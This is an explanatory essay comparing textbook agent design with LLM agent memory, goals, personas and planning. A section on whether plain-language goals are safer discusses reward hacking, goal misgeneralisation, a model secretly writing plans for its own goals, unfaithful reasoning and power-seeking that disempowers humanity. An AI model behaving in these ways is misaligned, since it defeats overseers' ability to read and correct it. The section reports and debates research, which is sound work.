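Suppose that on Monday the search tool returns "direct flight: 2 seats left", and the agent saves the line. On Thursday the user decides to book. A textbook agent with a model of ticket sales would have lowered its estimate of the remaining seats each day, and its state would now indicate that the flight is probably full. An LLM agent's memory module returns Monday's line unchanged. The language model may still reach the same conclusion, because its weights contain knowledge about how tickets sell, and it may search again before booking. But unless the software saves the new estimate, the agent has to work it out again next time.

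The textbook agent's state is an estimate of the present world, while memory as the surveys describe it is mostly a store of past text. Designers rely on the language model's weights for knowledge of how the world changes, but the weights may not contain a reliable model of the world.

An agent can estimate the present only from its built-in knowledge and what it has perceived and done, so storing the complete record loses nothing the estimate needs. According to *PABU* (2026), which proposes training a model to keep a compact summary of its progress, designers usually don't know how the environment behaves or how best to summarise a history. Standard LLM agents therefore base each action on the full history, supplied as a growing prompt.

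*NeSyFS* (2026) also objects that a growing prompt mixes relevant facts with irrelevant ones. It organises the agent's knowledge as a graph, so that the agent can find logically related facts together. Other systems shorten the history by summarising it. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) objects that these systems still don't represent how uncertain the agent should be about its environment, and instead has the agent write out its beliefs and state its confidence in each one.

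In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how ignoring uncertainty can cause lasting errors. An agent calls an online service, API X, several times, and each call times out. It stores the conclusion "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. If the service was only busy, the agent is unlikely to find out, because it no longer makes the call that would correct the mistake.

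The standard mathematical model of acting with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP can avoid this kind of error by keeping a belief state, which gives each possible state of the world a probability:

```
b(s) = P(the world is now in state s | all observations and actions so far)
```

If the agent believes there is a 60% chance that the service is busy and a 40% chance that it has shut down, it has a reason to try again later.

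Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, approximates this by storing several candidate conclusions, each with a probability p. When a new observation supports a conclusion with strength Δ, the probability becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. If p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4, the probability rises to 0.7, and a second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.82. BeliefMem had the best average results of the memory methods they compared on two benchmarks, one with questions about long conversations and one with simulated household tasks. This is evidence that the uncertainty other systems discard is useful.

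BeliefMem still falls short of a full belief state. The probabilities of competing conclusions need not add up to 1. They also change only when new evidence arrives, although entries drop in the retrieval ranking as they age. A textbook agent that knew busy services usually recover within an hour would revise its estimate of whether a service was still busy as time passed, without waiting for an observation.

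### Memory in the formal definitions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, define memory with equations. In simplified notation, for a single agent:

```
s′ ~ Ψ(s, a)        # the environment changes
M′ = E(F(M, φ))     # form new memories, then merge them into the store
m  = R(M, o, Q)     # retrieve what is useful now
a  = π(o, m, Q)     # choose an action
```

Here s is the state of the environment, M is the memory, o is the current observation, Q is the task, and φ is whatever the step has produced, such as tool outputs, partial plans or feedback. The textbook's update function takes a transition model as an input, but neither F nor E takes a model of the environment. Ψ describes the environment itself. In the simplest case Hu and colleagues give, forming a memory just means adding the latest observation to the store.

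However, the definition allows state estimation, though it doesn't require it. It imposes no structure on M, so a designer could keep an estimate of the present there, and F could be a call to a language model that uses what it has learned about how things change. The definition has no separate modules for short-term and long-term memory. Hu and colleagues treat these as two ways of using one store, depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it.

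*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 papers and describes memory in prose, as a system's ability to "retain, organize, and exploit information over time". It lists state estimation and memory management as separate mechanisms of an agent, which fits the distinction between state and memory. But some of the research it covers weakens that distinction. Memory-R1, for example, can delete an entry that new evidence contradicts. Other projects train agents by reinforcement learning (scored trial and error) to keep a compact memory that is sufficient for their later decisions. The researchers judge this memory by how well those decisions turn out, so it need not describe the world accurately.

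Du argues that memory plays the role of the belief state in a POMDP, and that LLM agents update it in a way similar to the classical methods, but messier. By this standard, a memory should preserve everything in the agent's history that matters for choosing good actions. Du illustrates how hard this is with an agent that is told on its first day to "never call the production database directly" and repeatedly summarises its history over a week. The instruction may survive the first summary but be missing by the third, after which the agent calls the database.

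Other definitions disagree about what memory is and where it belongs:

- *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* gives a narrow definition, in which memory derives only from the actions and observations in the current attempt at a task.
- *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) requires agents to maintain a belief state that represents their understanding of the environment.
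- *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) adds memory to a POMDP as a separate component with its own update rule.
- *From Storage to Experience* (2026) defines memory as an external repository that connects the model's fixed knowledge with a changing environment.
- *AtomMem* (2026) treats memory as part of the environment, so what the agent observes of it depends on actions such as reading.

The last of these, which places memory in the environment, departs furthest from the textbook, where internal state is part of the agent. On that view, retrieving a note is a kind of perception, and the note is a percept.

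### Perception as a change of format

Only some of the surveys' lists include perception. Where it appears, it mostly concerns the type of input and how to convert it into something the model can process. Arunkumar and colleagues, for example, define a perception function that turns the state of the environment into a partial observation, using image encoders or software that presents information as text. In CoALA, the agent's software converts all input into text, for instance by using a vision–language model to describe an image. Sumers and colleagues compare the result to a "text game", in which observations and actions are text.

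Huang and colleagues note that few LLM agents have an explicit sensory memory, because text has already been through the processing that raw images and sounds still need. Robots and agents that handle video are more likely to have something similar, such as a buffer that holds the last two to five seconds of sound and images.

This view of perception has no clear place for the textbook's sensor model, the agent's knowledge of how its percepts reflect the world. Arunkumar and colleagues write the observation as a subset of the true state, which allows for missing information but not false information. If a travel site shows yesterday's fare, that fare is not part of today's state. An agent with a sensor model could account for the delay.

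### Kinds of environment

How much state an agent needs depends on its environment. Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter classifies environments by five properties, and a designer can use most of them to work out what the agent doesn't need. The table applies them to two tools that the flight-booking agent might use. "Episodic" has a different meaning here than in "episodic memory".

| Property | Meaning | What the agent can do without | Calculator | Flight-booking site |
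|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action | Internal state | Yes | No, other buyers are out of sight |
| Deterministic | The current state and the action fix the next state | Allowing for uncertainty, if the environment is also accessible | Yes | No, a payment may fail |
| Episodic | Earlier actions do not affect later episodes | Thinking ahead | Yes | No, the outward flight limits the choice of return |
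| Static | Nothing changes while the agent deliberates | Checking the world while it decides | Yes | No, fares can change |
| Discrete | There are a limited number of distinct percepts and actions | – | Yes | Yes |

Sumers and colleagues instead divide environments into physical ones, where robots act; dialogue with people or other agents; and digital ones, such as games, websites and code. This division helps a designer decide what interface to build, such as an image-captioning model for a robot or a set of tool calls for a website. Digital environments are also cheaper and faster to work in than physical ones or conversations with people.

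Russell and Norvig considered a similar distinction, between real and artificial environments, and thought it unimportant. They cared instead about the complexity of the relationship between the agent's behaviour, its percepts and its goals. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but its task is simple because the lighting never changes, only one kind of part comes past, and the robot can only accept or reject it. A program that flies a simulated Boeing 747 has an artificial environment, but it has to choose among a wide variety of actions in real time.

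Without the older properties, a designer loses a way to work out in advance which parts an agent needs. The calculator and the booking site are both digital environments, although CoALA sets apart tools such as calculators as "single-use" because they keep no information between calls. A designer can tell from the five properties, but not from the label "digital", that an agent on the booking site has to keep track of things it cannot see and should check the fare again just before paying.

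Huang and colleagues divide environments differently, into simple ones with limited context and real-world ones in which the context "explodes". The context grows as interactions get longer, the environment gets more complex, and the agent works with more tools and other agents. This division concerns how much information an agent has to manage, but some of the textbook's properties reappear in their criticism of benchmarks. They object that many tests are static, such as questions about a frozen copy of Wikipedia, and that many are episodic, because the environment resets after each task. An agent that treats every stored fact as still true can do well on a static test, but on the booking site it would try to buy seats that had already been sold.

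## Goals become instructions and profiles

A textbook agent has an internal state that describes the current world and a goal that describes the desired one. LLM agents usually receive their goals as written instructions. Many also receive a profile, which specifies the role or character the model should take and has no counterpart in the textbook.

### Where the surveys put goals

In the textbook's goal-based design, the program predicts the result of each possible action and tests the prediction against the goal. When a single action is enough, the program could look like this:

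```
function GOAL-BASED-AGENT(percept)
    state ← UPDATE-STATE(state, percept)
    for each possible action
        outcome ← PREDICT(state, action)
        if GOAL-TEST(outcome) then return action
```

For a taxi, GOAL-TEST might compare the predicted location with the passenger's destination.

Russell and Norvig also use the word "goal" more loosely. In their 1995 chapter, designers list an agent's percepts, actions, goals and environment before writing its program. The goals of a medical diagnosis system are a healthy patient and low costs, and those of a refinery controller are high purity, yield and safety. They explain in a footnote that these goals describe the performance measure and need not appear inside the agent.

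The goals in Wang and colleagues' survey are closer to this looser sense. The survey lists them under the action module, as the intended outcomes of an agent's actions. Its three examples are completing a task (such as crafting an iron pickaxe in Minecraft), communicating with people or other agents, and exploring an unfamiliar environment. This classification sorts actions by purpose, but it doesn't specify where an agent keeps its goal or how the agent checks whether it has reached it. The purposes can also overlap, since an agent may ask a colleague a question to complete a task.

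CoALA keeps an agent's active goals in working memory, but Sumers and colleagues mention them only as an example of information carried over from one decision cycle to the next. Goals had a more definite role in the older production systems, where a rule's conditions could include goals.

*Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* comes closest to the textbook goal with "Objective", one of the five elements in its definition of an agent. An objective is a final state or condition that the agent must achieve, and the agent breaks down its task and plans accordingly. Designers usually write the agent's configuration, including its role, in a prompt. The survey groups this configuration with the language model, so an agent's role and its objective belong to separate elements. None of the five elements is a goal test, though the nearest, "rethink", usually relies on a language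 model's judgement.

### What a profile contains and who writes it

According to Wang and colleagues, the application largely determines which details of age, career, personality and relationships go into a profile. A simulation of human thinking, for example, needs psychological details. They describe three ways to make a profile:

| Method | How it works | Example | Strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
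| By hand | The designer writes each profile | "You are an outgoing person" | Flexible, but a lot of work for many agents |
| By a language model | The designer sets rules, perhaps with a few sample profiles, and the model writes the rest | RecAgent, whose simulated people have ages, personal traits and film preferences | Fast, but the profiles may be inconsistent or drift from what the designer wanted |
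| From survey data | The designer turns records of real people into prompts | GPT-3 in the role of participants in a US election survey, described by race, gender, age and state | Reflects a real population |

A designer can also combine these methods. To predict how a society might develop, Wang and colleagues suggest basing some agents on real data and writing others by hand for roles that don't exist yet.

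Much of this comes from social simulation, where the profile is part of the experiment. In the election example, researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants to see whether it would produce results similar to theirs. The characters in Generative Agents, the simulated town, share one language model, so they need different profiles to start out as different people.

Software development systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT also use profiles, in their case to divide up work among several LLM agents building a program together. The designers write each agent's role and responsibilities in advance. A programmer agent's profile has to specify its part of the job, but has little need for an age or a personality. Wang and colleagues put these profiles in the same module as profiles that describe people, although a list of responsibilities is closer to an instruction than to a description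 of a person.

### Does a profile do a goal's work?

Some profiles include explicit goals. Each character in Generative Agents has a written backstory that describes its job, relationships and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one of these characters, Sam Moore, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Sam wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people to vote for him.

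Other profiles only imply a goal. "You are a software tester" suggests that the agent should look for bugs, but doesn't specify which program to test or when to stop. "You are a travel assistant", from the flight-booking example, includes no flight or city, so the agent has nothing to book until the user makes a request.

A profile can still affect which flight the agent books. If the designer changes it to "You are a budget travel assistant", the model may be more likely to choose the £95 flight with a connection over the £140 direct one. Since the user's goal doesn't determine which flight to book, the profile works more like a standing preference than a goal, although it doesn't specify how strong the preference is.

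### Do personas improve performance?

Designers often give a model an expert role, hoping for better answers. Researchers usually call this role a persona and have tested whether it helps.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The questions covered 26 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Of the personas, 112 were occupations, and most of the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Some prompts gave the model the role ("You are a lawyer"), others gave it to the audience ("You are talking to a fireman"), and a control prompt contained only the question. Across nine open-weight models from four families, most personas made no significant difference compared with the control, a few made the answers worse, and none made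 them significantly better. Personas that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't.

Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results. This is weak evidence that the right persona helps, because random changes to the answers would probably make at least one of 162 attempts correct. Their methods for predicting the best persona in advance often did no better than choosing one at random.

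*Principled Personas* (2025) tested a wider range of tasks and found more favourable results for expert personas, which often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently made performance worse, even in the largest models. Prompts designed to prevent this worked for the most capable models but often failed for smaller ones. This is a reason to be cautious about profiles that include personal details the task doesn't need.

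Factual questions with one correct answer leave little room for a role to matter. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, therefore used tasks from real conversations in which a user had given the model a role. One task was to write a short hospital guideline on heart failure as a cardiologist. They made two versions of each task, identical except for the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Another language model then played the user for three to five turns.

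A program checked the constraints, and a language model marked each response against a checklist for everything else. The table shows how adding a persona changed the eight models' scores, in percentage points of each measure's scale.

| Measure | Smallest and largest change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Following the constraints | −30.1 to −17.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Avoiding unsupported details, such as invented citations | −2.5 to +0.9 | 2 of 8 |
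| Correctness of claims about the subject | −4.6 to +9.1 | 7 of 8 |
| Expert depth | −0.2 to +19.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Completeness and usability of the result | −4.7 to +16.1 | 7 of 8 |
| Consistency across turns | −4.8 to +7.6 | 7 of 8 |

The gains in depth and completeness remained after Ji and colleagues controlled for response length, but they varied a lot between models. Expert depth rose by almost 20 points in some of the Qwen models and by only 1 point in Llama 3.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with a persona. Every model became much worse at following constraints.

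These results help distinguish a profile from a goal. The instruction "Write a guideline without commas" sets a condition that the output must meet, as a textbook goal does. A profile such as "You are a cardiologist" changes how the model carries out the task. Adding this profile usually improved the content but made the models worse at meeting such conditions, so a profile can interfere with what the user asked for.

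Ji and colleagues also cite a possible explanation for why earlier results disagreed. PRISM, a 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues, found that expert personas helped on tasks that depend on a model's alignment training but hurt on tasks that require recalling knowledge. This finding fits the lack of benefit on MMLU. However, all of these experiments tested written answers, and an agent that uses tools might respond differently to a profile.

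### When the goal is a sentence

A designer could write the user's goal in the flight-booking example as a test:

```
destination = Lisbon  and  day = Friday  and  landing time < 18:00
```

A program can apply the test to every flight in the search results, and a given flight will always get the same result. But suppose the user writes, "Get me to Lisbon on Friday in time for dinner with a client." To use this goal, the agent has to work out when dinner is likely to start, how long the trip from the airport takes and whether the user needs to stop at a hotel first. A language model can often guess these details sensibly, so the user doesn't have to know which variables the program uses.

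A goal written as a sentence is also easy to replace. The textbook's goal-based taxi can switch to a new destination without new rules, but its program must be able to represent and test for the new goal. An LLM agent with suitable tools can go from "book a flight" to "find a restaurant the client would like" without any change to its code.

However, the agent depends on how the model interprets the request, which can vary with the wording and with everything else in the context, including the profile. If dinner starts at 7 p.m. but the model assumes it starts at 9, it may book the flight that lands at 7.20, and the user may miss dinner. The request also leaves trade-offs unstated, such as how much more the user would pay for a safer connection.

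The basic agent loop has no goal test either. It stops when the model replies without calling a tool, normally to report that the task is complete. If the booking failed and the model misread the error message, the loop would still end.

Some agents translate a goal written as a sentence back into a test. LLM-DP, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, uses a language model to convert its observations and objectives into a formal planning language, and a conventional planner then computes the actions. The model still has to interpret the goal, but a person can inspect the resulting formal statement and a program can check it.

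### Are goals in plain language safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that stating goals in natural language makes agents much safer. Their "language agents" consist of a language model and files of sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. They compare these with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores the agent's behaviour, and discuss three problems that such training can cause.

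The reward may not match what the designer wants. In a 2017 experiment, Popov and colleagues tried to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a designer could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model would not treat flipping a brick as stacking it.

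Even with a suitable reward, an agent may learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved the agents to one with many keys and few chests, the agents collected keys for their own sake. A designer can give a language agent the goal of opening chests and separately tell it that keys open them, so it has a reason to stop collecting keys once it has enough.

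It can also be hard to tell why a neural network does what it does, but people can look up a language agent's goals and plans in its files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model itself remains hard to interpret. They compare it to a human brain, since people can often understand each other's reasons without knowing what their neurons are doing.

They illustrate the possible benefit with a calculation. It starts from the researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates of four probabilities, conditional on the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals:

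1. It is much harder to build AGI systems that are unlikely to seek power than equally capable ones that lack this safeguard.
2. If so, some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power.
3. This permanently disempowers humanity.
4. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier statements are true, so multiplying them gives the overall risk:

```
Carlsmith's estimates:     0.40 × 0.65  × 0.40 × 0.95  ≈  10%
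With large reductions:     0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95  ≈  0.05%
With smaller reductions:   0.20 × 0.49  × 0.20 × 0.95  ≈  1.9%
```

The large reductions divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve the second. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose these factors for illustration, so the calculation shows how much their argument matters if it is right, but it is not further evidence for the argument.

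But the language model has also been trained, and that training can go wrong in the same ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. The model also explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful regardless of harm. Stating a goal in plain language avoids the need for a new reward function for each task, but the agent still relies on whatever the model learned from earlier rewards.

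Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether an advanced model could develop its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They think this would be very difficult, partly because the model is not told that its outputs control an agent. But in the basic loop of an LLM agent, the context describes the tools the model can use, so the model has at least some of this information. Their other reason is stronger. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

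Finding a plan in an agent's text is useful only if the text reflects what determines the agent's behaviour. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning that supported an answer hinted at in the prompt, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and that designers would not put such hints in an agent's prompts. But an agent also reads web pages, emails and messages that its designer did not write, and these can contain hints too.

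A commenter on the online forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. People plan using many beliefs and desires they have never written down. Similarly, the weights of an LLM agent's model contain knowledge and preferences that don't appear in the agent's files. These help the agent interpret a short instruction sensibly, but they also influence its choices in ways that can't all be found by reading the files.

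*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, a position paper, questions whether these agents can sustain coherent goals. It argues that they inherit problems from language models such as hallucination, unpredictability and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest controlling agents with written constraints such as "Do not harm humans", but Ji and colleagues found that adding a persona made models break many more of their written constraints. Those constraints covered things like format and length, so models may follow safety rules more reliably, but the results show that models don't always follow clear instructions.

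LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that communication in language is necessary for robustly aligning AI with human values. This supports stating goals in language, but language alone may not be enough to align an agent.

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents may be easier to align but argues that this would also help malicious users. If anyone can give an AI system a goal in plain language, so can a terrorist or criminal. Careless or misinformed people could also give it harmful goals by accident. Yum concludes that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

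Replying to Yum in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that there may be a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing a loss of control, but argues that Yum has not weighed the two properly. Some of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, would come from advances in AI whether or not anyone used language agents, so what matters is how much language agents would change the likelihood of each harm. The list also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main harm language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when translation software garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that the concern is about advanced agents that competently pursue goals nobody intended, and that failures in simple software are weak evidence about them.

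## Search and actuators become planning and tool use

A goal specifies an outcome but not how to reach it, so a textbook agent searches for a way to do so and then acts through its actuators. The surveys assign these two jobs to a planning module and an action module, each of which also covers functions that the textbook keeps separate.

### How a goal-based agent searches

Russell and Norvig write that a goal-based agent has to consider the question "What will happen if I do such-and-such?" When no single action reaches the goal, it has to answer this question for whole sequences of actions. A simple search program does so by working out the state that each action would lead to:

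```
function SEARCH(start, goal)
    options ← [(start, empty plan)]
    while options is not empty
        remove one pair (state, plan) from options
        if state satisfies goal then return plan
        for each action that is possible in state
            next ← RESULT(state, action)
            if next is new then add (next, plan + action) to options
    return failure
```

RESULT is the transition model. The search takes place before the agent acts, so a sequence that leads nowhere costs only computing time.

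*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong without a reliable transition model. They described to GPT-4 a tower of five blocks, which were, from top to bottom, b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1. The goal was to have b3 on b5, b1 on b2 and b4 on b1, and a block could have only one other block directly on top of it. The table compares GPT-4's answer with the plan from a classical planner, a program that searches in roughly the way shown above.

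| Step | GPT-4 | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 to the table | b5 to the table |
| 2 | b3 onto b5 | b3 onto b5 |
| 3 | b4 to the table | b4 to the table |
| 4 | b2 onto b5 | b2 to the table |
| 5 | b1 onto b2 | b1 onto b2 |
| 6 | b4 onto b1 | b4 onto b1 |

GPT-4's fourth step is impossible because b3 is already on b5. The planner can't make this mistake, since it calculates the state after every step and considers only the actions possible in that state.

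### The planning module

Wang and colleagues say the planning module is meant to give agents the human ability to break a complex task into simpler ones. They divide planning methods by whether the agent receives feedback after it acts.

The simplest way to plan without feedback is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps. The prompt can include worked examples or just an instruction such as "think step by step". HuggingGPT splits a task into subgoals and passes them to specialised models. Other methods, such as Tree of Thoughts, produce several lines of reasoning and choose among them. Still others hand the problem to an external planner.

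Feedback can come from three sources:

- **The environment.** Voyager, the Minecraft agent, uses error messages from the code it runs. The designers of DEPS, another Minecraft agent, found that being told a plan had failed was often too little to fix it, so their agent also receives an explanation of the failure.
- **People.** Inner Monologue, which follows instructions in a simulated 3D environment, can ask a person to describe the scene.
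- **Models.** A language model comments on the agent's output, and the agent revises it.

Wang and colleagues consider planning without feedback suitable mainly for simple tasks with few steps, because a first plan for a long task is rarely flawless and the environment may not respond as expected.

*Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes agents that break down the whole task at the start from agents that work out one or two subtasks at a time. The first approach keeps the subtasks closely tied to the original task, but a single error can ruin the plan unless the agent has a way to adjust it. The second adapts more easily, but over a long run the agent may drift from its goal.

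Their general definition of planning is:

```
(a₀, a₁, …, aₜ) = plan(E, g; Θ, P)
```

E is the environment, g the goal, Θ the language model's parameters and P the prompts. The output is a sequence of actions. The definition doesn't require the agent to predict any intermediate states, so GPT-4's impossible answer to the block problem counts as planning.

### ReAct: thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-known methods that use feedback from the environment. It starts with an agent that chooses each action from a context containing its earlier observations and actions, then expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", does not affect the environment or produce an observation, but it becomes part of the context for later steps.

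The loop works as follows:

1. The model receives the task, a few worked examples and everything that has happened so far.
2. It writes a thought, which the software adds to the context.
3. It writes an action, such as a search query.
4. The software carries out the action and adds the result, the observation, to the context.
5. The loop repeats until the model produces an action that ends the task.

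For tasks with many actions, the model can skip the thought on most passes. In the flight-booking example, a run might begin like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need Friday flights from Leeds to Lisbon. | Search for flights | Flights A, B and C, with fares and landing times |
| A lands after 6 p.m. B and C are early enough, and B is cheaper. | Book flight B | Payment failed because the card has expired |
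| The booking didn't go through, so I need another card. | Ask the user for one | New card details |

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B, a Google language model. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, its success rate was 71% with the best of six prompts and 48% with the worst. Without thoughts, the same agent reached at most 45%, and it often failed to split a goal into subgoals or lost track of what had already happened. On a simulated shopping site, thoughts raised the success rate from 30% to 40%.

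The results were less clear for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without searches. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

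Huang, Liu and colleagues later compared several methods on ALFWorld using an older OpenAI model. ReAct succeeded on 57% of tasks for $152. SayCan, which scores the available actions before choosing one, succeeded on 60% for $114.

It is also unclear how much of ReAct's success in ALFWorld comes from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the worked examples in the prompt always belonged to the same class of problem as the new task. For instance, an agent that had to heat an object saw two examples of heating objects. It could therefore have succeeded partly by copying a procedure, which is closer to following a rule than to planning.

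### LLM+P: translating the problem for a planner

Liu and colleagues' system, LLM+P, uses the language model as a translator and leaves the search to a classical planner. Such planners need a formal description of the problem, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The description consists of a domain file, which defines the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

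LLM+P has three steps. First, the language model turns the user's description into a problem file. For the tower of blocks, the file would contain:

```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4)
       (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b4 b1) (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5)))
```

Next, the planner searches for a plan. Finally, the language model translates the plan back into English.

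The table shows the percentage of tasks for which GPT-4 alone and LLM+P found a correct plan, out of 20 tasks of each kind. Both had a worked example in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |
| Building structures | 0 | 20 |
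| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |

Without the worked example, LLM+P solved none of the tasks. For the tower, GPT-4 used a term that wasn't in the domain file and omitted that b1 was on the table. A planner guarantees only that its plan solves the formal problem, so if the translation is wrong, the plan may solve a different task from the one described.

LLM+P comes very close to the textbook's goal-based design because it has an explicit state, goal and transition model. Liu and colleagues assume that a human expert writes the transition model as a domain file, so the method works only where someone can specify in advance what every action does.

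*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by having language models write the domain file too. A validation tool checks the files, and the models use its error messages to correct them. This brings the approach closer to ordinary use, but the plans are then only as reliable as the models' description of the world.

### When is a plan the result of a search?

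In the surveys, "planning" covers methods that choose actions in very different ways. An agent that writes down steps, unlike one that searches, doesn't have to predict outcomes or test them against the goal.

The flight-booking agent's plan was "search first, then book". A model could write this plan because almost every description of booking a flight has the steps in that order. A reflex agent with memory could produce the same behaviour from two rules: if there are no search results, search; if there are results, book. Russell and Norvig explain that a reflex agent doesn't need to consider the future because its designer has already worked out the right action for each case. For common tasks, a language model's training can likewise remove the need to consider the future.

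The table compares some of the surveys' planning methods by what happens before the agent acts.

| Method | Group in Wang and colleagues' survey | Does the method require predicted outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Without feedback | No, though the model may write some |
| Re-Prompting, which checks that each step's preconditions hold | Without feedback | Partly |
| RAP, which simulates plans with a world model | Without feedback | Yes |
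| LLM+P | Without feedback | Yes, the planner calculates them |
| ReAct | With feedback | No, it observes actual outcomes |
| SayPlan, which tests plans in a simulator | With feedback | Yes, the simulator supplies them |

The survey groups methods differently from the textbook. It puts chain of thought and LLM+P in the same group, although LLM+P always searches and chain of thought may not. It also puts SayPlan with ReAct, although SayPlan can find a mistake before its robot moves.

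Feedback can make up for a lack of prediction when mistakes are easy to correct. An agent can reword a web search that returns nothing useful, but if it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, it sees the mistake only after the money is spent.

An agent like ReAct can still be goal-based when it predicts an outcome in a thought and uses that prediction to choose its action. The same program can therefore behave like a reflex agent with memory on one task and a goal-based agent on another.

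One way to tell whether an agent predicts outcomes or follows the usual steps is to change what an action does and see whether the plan changes. The textbook's goal-based taxi brakes earlier in the rain because it has updated its model of the brakes. Suppose the flight-booking agent learns that the site will now hold a seat for an hour for free. An agent that predicts outcomes could hold flight B while it asks the user about the connection, whereas one that follows the usual steps would still buy a ticket immediately. The test isn't conclusive, because the model may also have learned a rule for holding seats.

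### Can language models plan?

Early tests suggested that they could not. *PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning problems for language models, many of them in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4, the better of the two models tested, failed most kinds of Blocksworld test. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the problem by giving the objects and actions unrelated names. The new names don't affect a program that searches, but a model that relies on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks should do worse.

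Planning results began to improve in September 2024 with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) treats it as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model". According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery versions, of which earlier models had solved a few percent at best, and 37.3% of the versions with random names. Its performance fell quickly on larger problems.

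Reasoning models now compete with specialised planners on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the full PDDL description and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task. A program checked every plan. The table includes two of the three planners, one of which, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the competition.

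| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

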